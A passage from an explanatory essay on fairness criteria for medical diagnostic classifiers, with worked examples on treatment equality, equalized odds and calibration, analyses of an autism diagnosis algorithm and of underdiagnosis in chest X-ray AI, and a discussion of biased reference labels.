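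Because the error rates are equal, imbalance is zero and the whole 0.040 must be miscalibration. The 73% assigned to a positive result is far too high for group A, where the true figure is 47%, and too low for group B, where it is 84%. An adjustment that left the mean squared error unchanged could move some of the 0.040 from miscalibration to imbalance, but could not reduce the total. A more accurate classifier or a smaller difference in prevalence would reduce it.

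The total can also make a classifier look fairer than it is, because its terms are signed and a disparity against group A among ill patients can cancel one against group B among healthy patients. Elzayn and Goldin say explicitly that this cancellation is arithmetic and doesn't make the offset acceptable.

### Choosing among them

Someone therefore has to choose which criterion to prioritize, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases that choice on how the result will be used. For a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For a score that a physician reads against a single threshold, calibration matters most. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, measures the main criteria and lets the institution using the model decide which violations it can't accept.

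A classifier usually has to be adjusted to have equal error rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues do this after training by giving each group its own threshold and, where that isn't enough, randomising some of the decisions. A hospital using this method has to know every patient's group at the time of diagnosis and be willing to treat two patients with the same score differently.

Matos and colleagues have a more general complaint, which applies to all four criteria here. Each one depends on a threshold, and thresholds may differ between hospitals. They often prefer comparisons of the probabilities themselves, and among the 63 metrics they found just one that measures clinical usefulness, the net benefit in each subgroup. (Whether patients have a moral claim to any of these equalities is a separate dispute.)

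### What treatment equality measures

Treatment equality is the criterion closest to over-prediction, and people often misread it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes it as agreeing "exactly" with separation, which is another name for equalized odds. The two groups of 1,000 refute this, since their error rates are identical and their ratios are 4.5 and 0.75. Writing out the ratio shows where prevalence enters:

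FP / FN = (FPR / FNR) × (1 − p) / p

If the error rates are equal, the ratios can match only when prevalence does too.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), which defined treatment equality, contains a similar example. A hypothetical algorithm predicts failure on parole with false positive and false negative rates of 40% for both women and men. Half of the women and two thirds of the men fail, so the algorithm makes one false negative per false positive among the women and two among the men.

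Treatment equality does not imply equal error rates either. Suppose a hospital discards a random half of the positive results in group A. The classifier now makes 45 false alarms and misses 60 ill patients in that group, a ratio of 0.75, the same as in group B. This satisfies treatment equality, but the classifier misses 60% of the ill patients in group A and 20% in group B.

Berk and colleagues chose the word "treatment" because they saw the ratio as a policy lever. They also call it a cost ratio, and read the men's table as making false positives twice as costly as false negatives. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020), a later paper co-written by Berk, calls for the two errors to have the same relative costs in every group. That is reasonable, but the error counts don't show whether a classifier does this. If a miss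 is nine times as costly as a false alarm and the scan finding is available, the rule that minimizes total cost makes 180 false alarms and 40 misses in a group where 10% of patients are ill. In a group where 40% are ill, the rule that minimizes total cost labels everyone ill, making 600 false alarms and no misses. The ratio of false alarms to misses is therefore 4.5 in the first group and undefined in the second, even though the relative costs are the same.

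Treatment equality compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. A ratio above 1 means that the classifier over-predicts the disease in that group, and a ratio below 1 means that it under-predicts it. The ratio doesn't show how many errors there are (3 false positives and 4 false negatives give the same ratio as 300 and 400) or a patient's risk of either error.

Auditors who want this comparison would do better to report the share of errors that are false positives, which here is 82% in group A and 43% in group B. This share contains the same information as the ratio of false positives to false negatives, but it always lies between 0% and 100%, whereas the ratio can become very large when false negatives are rare.

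### An algorithm for diagnosing autism in toddlers

*Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly all of these criteria to one classifier. The study included 639 toddlers in Illinois who were already receiving help for developmental delays. A team of experts reviewed recordings and questionnaires and diagnosed autism in 80.4% of the toddlers.

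The algorithm combines questionnaires from caregivers and therapists with parts of two existing instruments. The TELE-ASD-PEDS (TAP) is an observation by video call, and the Toddler Autism Symptom Interview (TASI) is a caregiver interview. The researchers fitted the algorithm on 426 children and tested it on the other 213. It outputs a probability and labels the child "likely non-autistic" below 0.50, "needs further evaluation" from 0.50 to 0.75, and "likely autistic" above 0.75. For the fairness analysis, the researchers counted "needs further evaluation" as not autistic.

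On the test sample, the algorithm identified 90% of autistic children and correctly ruled out autism in 84% of the others. When it classified a child as autistic, it was right 97% of the time.

The paper's results make sense only after its descriptions of the criteria are corrected. Equalized odds conditions on the child's true state and predictive parity on the test result, but the paper reverses them. It also defines parity of predictive values as a ratio, where higher is better, but the published figures work only as differences, where lower is better. Its figure for equalized odds is the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in specificity (the share of non-autistic children correctly cleared).

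| Groups compared | Accuracy | Equalized odds | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Ratio of false positives to false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys and girls | 0.076 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.155 | 0.438 |
| Black and white | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.333 |
| Other races and white | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.046 | 0.180 | 0.333 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 0.089 | 0.113 | 0.045 | 0.154 | 0.000 |
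| Caregiver concerned beforehand or not | 0.022 | 0.164 | 0.009 | 0.129 | 0.233 |
| Cognitive delay or not | 0.176 | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.205 | 0.500 |

Treatment equality and equalized odds give different results here too. Hispanic and non-Hispanic children have identical ratios of false positives to false negatives, but one of their error rates differs by 11 percentage points. For the TASI on its own, error rates for boys and girls differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the ratios differ by 3.75.

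Kaat and colleagues conclude that the algorithm may underdiagnose children in minoritized groups. Their main evidence is that false positives were rarer in those groups. There were none among girls or among children with cognitive delays, and only one among Black children. But false positives occur only in children who aren't autistic. Measuring underdiagnosis requires counting false negatives, the autistic children whom the algorithm missed.

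The paper doesn't report those counts by group, but its published figures determine them for three of the six comparisons. The counts below reproduce all five published figures in each comparison, and the counts for each pair of groups add up to the same totals.

| Children | Autistic | Missed | Not autistic | Wrongly labelled autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 121 | 16 (13%) | 28 | 7 (25%) |
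| Girls | 51 | 5 (10%) | 13 | 0 |
| No cognitive delay | 55 | 14 (25%) | 35 | 7 (20%) |
| Cognitive delay | 117 | 7 (6%) | 6 | 0 |
| Caregiver concerned beforehand | 140 | 15 (11%) | 26 | 6 (23%) |
| Caregiver not concerned | 32 | 6 (19%) | 15 | 1 (7%) |

(The totals imply a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 83%, slightly below the published 90% and 84%, so the paper's two sets of results may rest on slightly different thresholds or samples.)

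The inference is wrong for sex and cognitive delay. The algorithm missed girls no more often than boys, and it missed children without a cognitive delay four times as often as children with one. The inference may be right for children whose caregivers had no earlier concern, since the algorithm missed 19% of them and 11% of the others. The counts for race and ethnicity can't be recovered in the same way, but the equalized odds figures imply that miss rates differ by at most 10 percentage points between Black and white children, and by at most about 18 between children of other races and white children. All of these comparisons are uncertain because the whole sample had only 7 false positives and 21 misses.

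Kaat and colleagues report more false negatives among children with cognitive delays, but this is true only as a share of negative results. The algorithm gave 13 children with delays a negative result, and 7 of those results (54%) were wrong, compared with 14 of 42 (33%) for children without delays. Because 95% of the children with delays in this sample were autistic, even a classifier that rarely misses autistic children would be wrong in many of its few negative results. The 54% figure is the one a clinician needs when deciding whether to trust a negative result. A parent asking whether the algorithm is likely to miss an autistic child needs the miss rate, which was 6% among autistic children with delays.

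Whether the algorithm erred more towards missing autism overall also depends on whether errors are compared as counts or rates. It made 21 false negatives and 7 false positives, and an exact McNemar test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.013. But four in five of the children were autistic, and the false positive rate was higher than the false negative rate. On the published figures, the algorithm missed 10% of autistic children and wrongly labelled 16% of the others as autistic. Among 1,000 children of whom 200 were autistic, those rates would produce 20 false negatives and 128 false positives.

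The balance between missed diagnoses and false positives also depends on how the middle category, "needs further evaluation", is counted. If it counted as a positive result, the algorithm would miss only 2% of autistic children and wrongly flag 22% of the others. So most of the children counted as missed would in practice get a further assessment.

The TAP and the TASI, scored by their own rules, tended to over-diagnose autism. In some groups they missed no cases, so the ratio of false positives to misses was undefined. The algorithm leans towards missing autism instead, probably in large part because of its upper threshold. If its probabilities are calibrated, a threshold of 0.75 amounts to counting a false positive as three times as bad as a miss.

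Kaat and colleagues argue that the algorithm only carried forward bias already in the instruments. Their figures partly support this. The algorithm's gap in error rates is smaller than that of either instrument for other races, Hispanic ethnicity, earlier concern and cognitive delay, but for sex it is 25 points, compared with 16 for the TAP and 2 for the TASI.

### Three or more diagnoses

With three or more possible diagnoses, a patient can be misdiagnosed in more than one way, so two groups with equal sensitivity can still differ in the errors they receive. Suppose the bowel disease classifier correctly identifies 37% of both men and women with colitis. It classifies 51% of the men as having Crohn's disease and 12% as having neither disease, and these two shares are swapped for women. Women with colitis are then about four times as likely as men with colitis to be left without a diagnosis.

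Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, propose a criterion for this, which they call off-diagonal equality because the errors lie off the diagonal of the confusion matrix:

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, B), for every pair of different diagnoses j and k

The condition requires that patients whose true diagnosis is j be equally likely in both groups to receive the wrong diagnosis k. The classifier above violates it by 39 percentage points for colitis misdiagnosed as Crohn's, and by the same amount for colitis misdiagnosed as neither disease.

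When off-diagonal equality holds exactly, it is the same as equalized odds for several diagnoses. The rates in each row of the matrix add up to 1, so if all the error rates match between groups, the rates of correct answers must match too. The errors can still differ when the rates of correct answers match, as the colitis patients show. Grazioso and colleagues still report off-diagonal equality separately because real classifiers never meet it exactly, and the largest gap among the errors is useful to know.

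Accuracy hides even more. In one of their examples, a triage system sorts patients as routine, urgent or emergency and is 85% accurate in every group. In one group, all the errors are routine patients labeled urgent. In another, they are all emergencies labeled routine. For fever cases, Gabriel and Olawuyi assign a penalty of 1 to the equivalent of labeling a routine patient urgent and 20 to the equivalent of labeling an emergency routine. With those penalties, the average per patient would be 0.15 in the first group and 3 in the second.

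Treatment equality is less simple with three outcomes because, as Berk and colleagues note, there are then three ratios to compare between groups. In the bowel disease table, which covers both sexes together, one of those ratios is 26 to 3 and another is 15 to 15, so a single figure could not represent all three.

Having more than two diagnoses doesn't remove the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable answers. Grazioso and colleagues prove that it persists whenever the groups have a different mix of diagnoses and the classifier sometimes gives the same label to patients with each diagnosis. They also found a new way for equalized odds and demographic parity to hold together, which can't happen with two diagnoses unless the classifier is useless. For example, suppose a classifier detects bowel disease but can't tell colitis from Crohn's, and two groups differ only in how many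 of their patients have one rather than the other. Both criteria hold because the classifier's labels don't depend on which of the two diseases a patient has.

Auditors often avoid comparing all these cells by taking one diagnosis at a time and pooling the others as "the rest", but this makes gaps between groups look smaller. If men and women each had the same mix of diseases as the original sample, and all other error rates were equal, the audit of Crohn's against the rest would show a gap of 19 points instead of 39. The audit of "neither" would show a gap of 14 points, and the audit of colitis would show no gap.

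Grazioso and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of data, neither of them medical. One sorts US adults into three classes by income and education, and the other sorts students into dropouts, graduates and those still enrolled. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared the largest gap in the full matrix with the gap for each class against the rest. These are the gaps in equalized odds, in percentage points:

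| Data and groups | Full matrix | Class with the largest gap against the rest | Class with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, by sex | 33 | 33 | 9 |
| Students, by gender | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Students, international or not | 42 | 26 | 19 |
| Students, by gender and international status together | 61 | 45 | 40 |

They report that the one-against-rest method understates disparities by up to 0.40 across all their criteria, and call it an unreliable basis for audits. That figure compares the worst gap anywhere in the matrix with the gap for a single class, so it overstates how much the method has to miss. An auditor who checked every class against the rest and kept the worst result would find the full gap for the adults, but would understate it by 3 points for the students compared by gender and by 15 to 17 points in the other two comparisons.

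Losses of that size are still serious, though only 2.5% of the students were international, so a few cases could have produced the worst cell. Calculating the full matrix requires no extra data, so an auditor may as well do it and report how many patients the largest gap is based on.

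## Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray AI and what opposite error rates show

Much of the debate about unequal errors in medical AI concerns chest X-rays. *CheXclusion* (2020) compared how often classifiers detected disease in different patient groups across four datasets. Detection was worse for female patients than for male patients in all four, although the datasets had only slightly fewer women than men. It was also consistently poor for patients under 20 and, in the one dataset that recorded race and insurance, for Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

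In 2021 some of the same researchers turned to underdiagnosis, the error that leaves an ill patient with no diagnosis at all.

### The 2021 study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used three public collections of chest X-rays.

| Collection | Source | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 223,648 | 64,740 |
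| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 |

They also merged the three sets into a fourth, with 707,626 images. They trained the same kind of neural network five times on each of the four sets, from different random starting points, and averaged the results. They gave the network only the images and applied a single threshold to every patient.

In MIMIC-CXR, the classifiers wrongly assigned "no finding" more often to ill patients who were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the underdiagnosis rate further. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid had the highest rates.

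The results for race and insurance come from MIMIC-CXR alone. The hospital recorded those details only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images lack them, and the comparison covers an unusually ill group of the hospital's patients.

The merged set and CheXpert showed the same pattern for sex and youth, but in ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the small number of patients over 80 and a "no finding" label based on a different list of diseases. The NIH Clinical Center also admits only people with an illness that its researchers are studying.

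### The inference from opposite error rates

A high underdiagnosis rate could simply mean that a classifier is less reliable for some patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues rejected that explanation with an argument about the other error, overdiagnosis:

1. If a classifier's answers for a group were noisier, as though someone had flipped some of them at random, both error rates would rise in that group.
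2. In the data, the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis.
3. So random error can't explain the difference.
4. The classifier must be selectively labelling these patients healthy.

They described the pattern as "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis". It appeared in all the collections, except among the youngest and oldest patients in ChestX-ray14. They suspected that the classifiers had learned and amplified doctors' tendency to miss disease in these groups.

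Suppose a classifier gives every image a "no finding" score and labels the patient healthy if the score is above 1. In group A, ill patients' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and healthy patients' scores follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is one standard deviation from each centre, so 16% of ill patients score above it and 16% of healthy patients score below it.

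Every score in group B is 0.5 points higher. Scores in groups C and D are noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and every score in group D is also 1 point higher.

| Group | Underdiagnosis | Overdiagnosis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: baseline | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| B: scores 0.5 higher | 31% | 7% | 0.92 |
| C: noisier scores | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| D: noisier scores, 1 point higher | 50% | 9% | 0.83 |

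Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues ruled out the case that group C represents, and they were right that noise alone wouldn't produce opposite error rates. In group B, one error rate is higher than in group A and the other is lower, although the classifier separates ill from healthy patients exactly as well in both groups. Setting group B's threshold to 1.5 would bring both of its error rates back to 16%.

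So opposite movement in the error rates shows that a group's scores have shifted relative to the threshold, but not why. It doesn't rule out noise either, because group D has the same opposite movement and the classifier performs considerably worse on it than on group B. To tell these two groups apart, an auditor also has to look at the AUC for each.

### The prevalence and case-mix objection

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, offered a less sinister cause for such a shift. The groups in these collections differ in age and in how much disease they have. Here is the share of CheXpert images labelled "no finding" for women:

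| Women | Over 40 | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 15% |
| Asian | 9% | 14% |
| Black | 9% | 21% |

They argue that, with differences this large, we should expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates even if the relation between what an image shows and which disease is present is the same in every group. The increase in underdiagnosis was mostly in young patients.

But a group's prevalence can affect its error rates only if something connects prevalence with the group's scores. Adding more healthy patients of the same kind changes neither the underdiagnosis rate nor the overdiagnosis rate.

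One possible connection is that the classifier can estimate age from the image and has learned that younger people are more often healthy. For Black women in CheXpert, an increase in the rate of "no finding" from 9% to 21% multiplies its odds by 2.7. In the example above, one extra point of score multiplies the odds of being healthy by about 7.4, so a factor of 2.7 corresponds to almost exactly half a point. The error rates of a well-calibrated classifier that recognised age would therefore shift from group A's to group B's just because it used the prevalence correctly.

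The mix of diseases among ill patients may also contribute to the gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their classifiers missed were less likely than other ill patients to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and more likely to have a lung lesion. Counts in a later study by the same critics imply that, in a test set from MIMIC-CXR, 26% of Black patients' abnormal images showed an effusion, compared with 38% of white patients'. A classifier that detected each disease equally well in both groups would then miss a larger share of ill Black patients than of ill white patients.

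Disease mix alone can't produce the whole pattern, because it affects only ill patients and overdiagnosis concerns healthy ones. But if healthy young lungs also look clearer than healthy old ones, overdiagnosis would be less common among the young too.

Bernhardt and colleagues say they aren't calling the models fair. The rest of their objection concerns mislabelled test data. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a related criticism in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, arguing that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference to a group.

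### The original authors' position

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They had already acknowledged the unequal prevalence in their original paper and said that equal underdiagnosis rates were desirable regardless.

The same paper used prevalence to explain a result that ran the other way. Among patients labelled "no finding", the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women than for men, and lower for the young than for the old. By that measure the classifiers favoured the groups they underdiagnosed. The example reproduces this if 9% of group A and 21% of group B are healthy:

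| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 910 | 790 |
| Ill but labelled "no finding" | 144 | 244 |
| Healthy and labelled "no finding" | 76 | 196 |
| Share of "no finding" results that are wrong | 66% | 55% |

An ill patient in group B is about twice as likely as one in group A to get a false all-clear, but an all-clear in group B is more likely to be correct.

If the problem is a shift relative to the threshold, one remedy is to set a different threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues say this could easily equalise underdiagnosis but could leave large gaps in overdiagnosis. Combining their categories for sex, age, race and insurance would also require 180 thresholds, many for groups with too few patients to set one reliably.

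### Comparing similar patients

The critics' explanation can be tested by making the groups more alike. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained the same type of network on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They then resampled the test images so that the race groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. These are the error rates in MIMIC-CXR:

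| Error | White | Black | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, labelled "no finding" | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Healthy, not labelled "no finding" | 25% | 20% | 26% | 23% |
| Effusion missed | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| False alarm for effusion | 22% | 15% | 22% | 16% |

Before resampling, the two "no finding" error rates differed between the groups in opposite directions, as in 2021, while the AUC was 0.85 for both groups. Resampling removed most of the underdiagnosis gap, and all of it in CheXpert, where it had been only 3 percentage points. Since changing the number of healthy patients alone can't alter these rates, the improvement must have come from matching age or the mix of diseases.

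The gap for effusion hardly changed. Black patients with an effusion were still 5 percentage points more likely to have it missed, and the gap in CheXpert was about 6 points both before and after. So case mix explains much of the gap for "no finding" but little of the gap for effusion, the only specific disease that Glocker and colleagues examined.

They also tested each model on the other hospital's images and found much the same gaps. They take this as a sign that the gaps come from the make-up of the test set rather than from the model. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, because both collections come from US hospitals and were labeled by the same kind of software, so the two models could have learned the same bias.

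Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, built a test set of 1,757 MIMIC-CXR images, one per patient, with roughly equal numbers of each disease across five race groups. The "no finding" gap between races was still statistically significant, and AUC again did not differ significantly. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to the mix of diseases alone, although they didn't match the groups for age.

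Lotfinia and colleagues made by far the largest comparison, using 117 chest X-ray classifiers that each tested for one of 13 findings. In their study, a false positive means that a classifier reported disease that was absent.

| Race differences within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
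| Classifiers with a significant gap in AUC | 0 | 0 |

The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, one race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance.

Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the median classifier raised a false alarm on 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients' images without the finding and detected the finding in 50% of their images with it. For white patients, the figures were 28% and 70%. If we fit the bell curves from the earlier example to these medians, the images with and without the finding are 1.1 standard deviations apart in both groups, and Hispanic or Latino patients' disease scores are about half a standard deviation lower. The fit is rough because the medians come from many classifiers, but the pattern looks very similar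 to that of groups A and B.

The lack of a significant difference in AUC (0 of 117) does not rule out a moderate difference in how well the classifiers separate ill from healthy patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the median AUC gap between the best and worst race groups was 0.060, but a typical classifier would have needed a gap of about 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests.

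The gap in false positive rates didn't depend on how researchers had trained the image encoder. The median gap was still about 10 points when they trained one on equal numbers of images from each race group, and an untrained encoder with random weights had a gap of 9. A hospital is therefore unlikely to fix the problem by choosing a different encoder.

Studies that report only the AUC will miss all of this, because groups A and B would look identical. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) balances its test sets as Glocker and colleagues did, so that prevalence doesn't distort the comparison, but then evaluates the models by AUC.

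### Age and the way the image was taken

Researchers most often blame age, and Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest that it needs to be handled separately. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers. A new threshold often won't be enough to correct for age, because these classifiers are worse at separating ill from healthy patients in some age groups.

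Age also explains most of the gaps by insurance. Medicare mainly covers older people, and patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the Medicare images but only 28% of the Medicaid ones. The false positive rate differed significantly by insurance in 116 classifiers. When the researchers compared patients of similar age in the same hospital, the number fell to 18.

The gaps by race were more persistent. Among patients in the same hospital and age band whose X-rays used the same view, the false positive rate still differed significantly by race in 88 classifiers.

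The view is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Staff often take front-to-back images at the bedside of patients who are too ill to stand, so the view can indicate how ill someone is. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter reduced the underdiagnosis gap between race groups by setting a separate threshold for each view. Hospitals can apply these thresholds without knowing a patient's race, because they only need to know the view.

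*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), which shares authors with the 2021 study, suggests that the age gaps may be partly due to errors in the "no finding" labels.

### Vision-language models against radiologists

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, CheXzero did not learn from labelled diagnoses, so it might avoid some of the bias in those labels. Yang and colleagues tested it on five collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

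On MIMIC-CXR, it showed the pattern from 2021, with higher underdiagnosis rates and lower overdiagnosis rates for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. Underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also compared the model with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. For three findings, including effusion, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

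Unlike the gap alone, the comparison with radiologists counts against an explanation based purely on case mix. The radiologists read the same images, so if disease were simply harder to see in Black patients, they should have missed more of it too.

The test used only 666 images, however. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert images, and at that share the test would include only about 36 images from them, with fewer still showing any given disease. The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which so few images can hardly support. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent observations. The researchers also averaged the three radiologists' results, which would make their gaps look smaller if one missed more diagnoses in women and another missed more in men.

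In the Spanish collection PadChest, the rate of missed findings differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings examined. It differed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. For tracheostomy tubes the age gap was 100 points, so the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. There were 163 images with these tubes across all ages, and a gap that large suggests that one of the two groups had very few.

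Training without labels did not consistently reduce the gaps. Compared with a conventional classifier of similar accuracy, CheXzero, which was trained this way, had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on the other datasets.

### Do the models use race, sex and age?

Yang and colleagues propose that CheXzero's gaps may arise because it encodes patients' sex, age and race. A simple statistical model given only CheXzero's internal representation of an image could identify women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists did worse at guessing age from the images and were barely better than chance at guessing race. Trafton's MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes related research in which models seemed to use such traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

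Glocker and colleagues think this kind of test proves too little. A network's last layer sets how much each feature counts towards a diagnosis, and it may give no weight to the ones that reveal race. Being able to extract race from the features is necessary for the model to use it, but not sufficient. They compare this method to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

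Even if a model uses age, it may do so as a doctor would. The calculation for women in CheXpert shows that a classifier could produce opposite error rates by correctly learning that younger patients are more often healthy. Race is a harder case, because a link between race and disease in one hospital's records may reflect who comes to that hospital and may not hold elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues added information about the patient to the model's prompt, for example that the patient was female. This reduced the gaps for "no finding" and lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

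### Newer foundation models

Two conference abstracts from 2025 report tests of foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, used 243,331 images from MIMIC-CXR. The underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black than for white patients by 7.1 percentage points with a conventional classifier, 8.5 with RadDino and 6.6 with Google's model. Retraining on labels that a language model had extracted from the radiologists' reports reduced these gaps by about a fifth, so part of the original gap may have come from the labels.

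In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues used three foundation models to classify 1.3 million images as normal or abnormal. The largest gaps were between age groups, up to 28 points in underdiagnosis and 30 in overdiagnosis. A better method of classifying the models' output raised the AUC for frontal images from 0.83–0.87 to 0.95–0.97, but gaps between groups remained.

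*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data, such as images from another hospital. The datasets it lists also differ in the share of images labelled "no finding", which is 10% in CheXpert, 40% in MIMIC-CXR and 54% in ChestX-ray14.

### Rare findings and the choice of threshold

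The typical size of these gaps is hard to estimate. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed studies that reported sensitivity differences of 6 to 28 percentage points on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but found that their definitions of disparity varied too much to combine the results. Part of the difficulty is that research teams set their thresholds differently.

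Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, isolated the effect of the threshold for rare findings by applying two sets of thresholds to the same image scores. The usual thresholds maximised F1 for each finding. The alternative thresholds minimised misses in the group with the most misses, while keeping at least 5% of positive results correct on the images used to set the thresholds. The table shows how many of every 100 rare findings the classifier missed. VinDr-CXR is a collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam.

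| | Usual thresholds | Alternative thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, average | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Sex with the most misses | 50.7 | 15.7 |
| Age group with the most misses | 63.3 | 13.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, average | 86.6 | 74.1 |
| Sex with the most misses | 91.2 | 79.5 |
| Age group with the most misses | 98.3 | 87.3 |
| Race group with the most misses | 94.5 | 88.0 |
| Insurance group with the most misses | 90.2 | 81.9 |

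In VinDr-CXR, the worst groups have fewer misses than the average. That can happen because about half of the test images have no usable record of sex and 69% have none of age, so the group figures leave out many patients. The test set also has only 56 rare findings.

The MIMIC-CXR results, based on 2,889 rare findings, are less encouraging. The alternative thresholds, which were lower, reduced the miss rate in every worst-off group, but by less than they reduced the average. The miss rate of the worst-off race group rose from 8 to 14 points above the average.

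They also created a lot of work by raising the number of rare findings the classifier reported in VinDr-CXR from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 images. That is more than 580 reported findings in a test set with 56 real cases, so at least nine in ten were wrong. Requiring 10% of positive results to be correct instead of 5% cut the number to 18.2 per 100 images and raised the average miss rate only from 26.9% to 31.3%. In MIMIC-CXR, the stricter requirement cut reported findings from 19.3 to 7.1 per 100 images, but the classifier then missed 81.1% of rare findings instead of 74.1%.

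Training methods designed to help neglected patients were less effective. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the worst-performing group, missed 88.8% of the rare findings in MIMIC-CXR at the usual thresholds, slightly more than ordinary training did. In VinDr-CXR, a method meant to help with rare diseases reduced the average number of misses but changed which sex had more of them.

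## When the reference diagnosis is itself biased

So far we have calculated every error rate as if the reference diagnosis were correct. But the reference often comes from doctors' records, and doctors may have missed a disease more often in one group of patients than in another. An audit that relies on such records can find bias where there is none or fail to detect real bias.

### How an audit can reverse the truth

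Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in group A are ill, but their doctors recorded 60 of the 200 as healthy. On paper the group has 140 ill patients and 860 healthy ones. Group B has the same size and the same amount of disease, and its doctors missed nobody. An auditor tests two classifiers, one that is always right and one that reproduces the records exactly. These are their results in group A:

| | Perfect classifier | Classifier that copies the records |
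|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled ill | 200 | 140 |
| False alarms, judged by the records | 60 of 860 (7%) | 0 |
| Missed cases, judged by the records | 0 | 0 |
| Real false alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Real missed cases | 0 | 60 of 200 (30%) |

In group B, neither classifier makes an error by either standard. The auditor would conclude that the perfect classifier overdiagnoses group A and that the copying classifier treats both groups alike. McNemar's test wouldn't help, because 60 false alarms and no misses would look like overwhelming evidence of over-prediction. If the hospital then raised the perfect classifier's threshold for group A, the classifier would start repeating the doctors' mistakes.

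Real classifiers are less extreme, and how misleading the records are depends on which patients the doctors missed. We can reuse the baseline bell curves from the chest X-ray discussion, where both error rates were 16%, and assume that 20% of each group is ill. The classifier learns from the records, can recognise a patient's group from the image, and flags anyone whose probability of being recorded as ill exceeds 20%.

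| Doctors' errors in the group | Real misses | Misses by the records | Real false alarms | False alarms by the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Missed 30% of the ill at random | 22% | 22% | 11% | 16% |
| Missed the 30% with the faintest signs | 30% | 0% | 7% | 7% |

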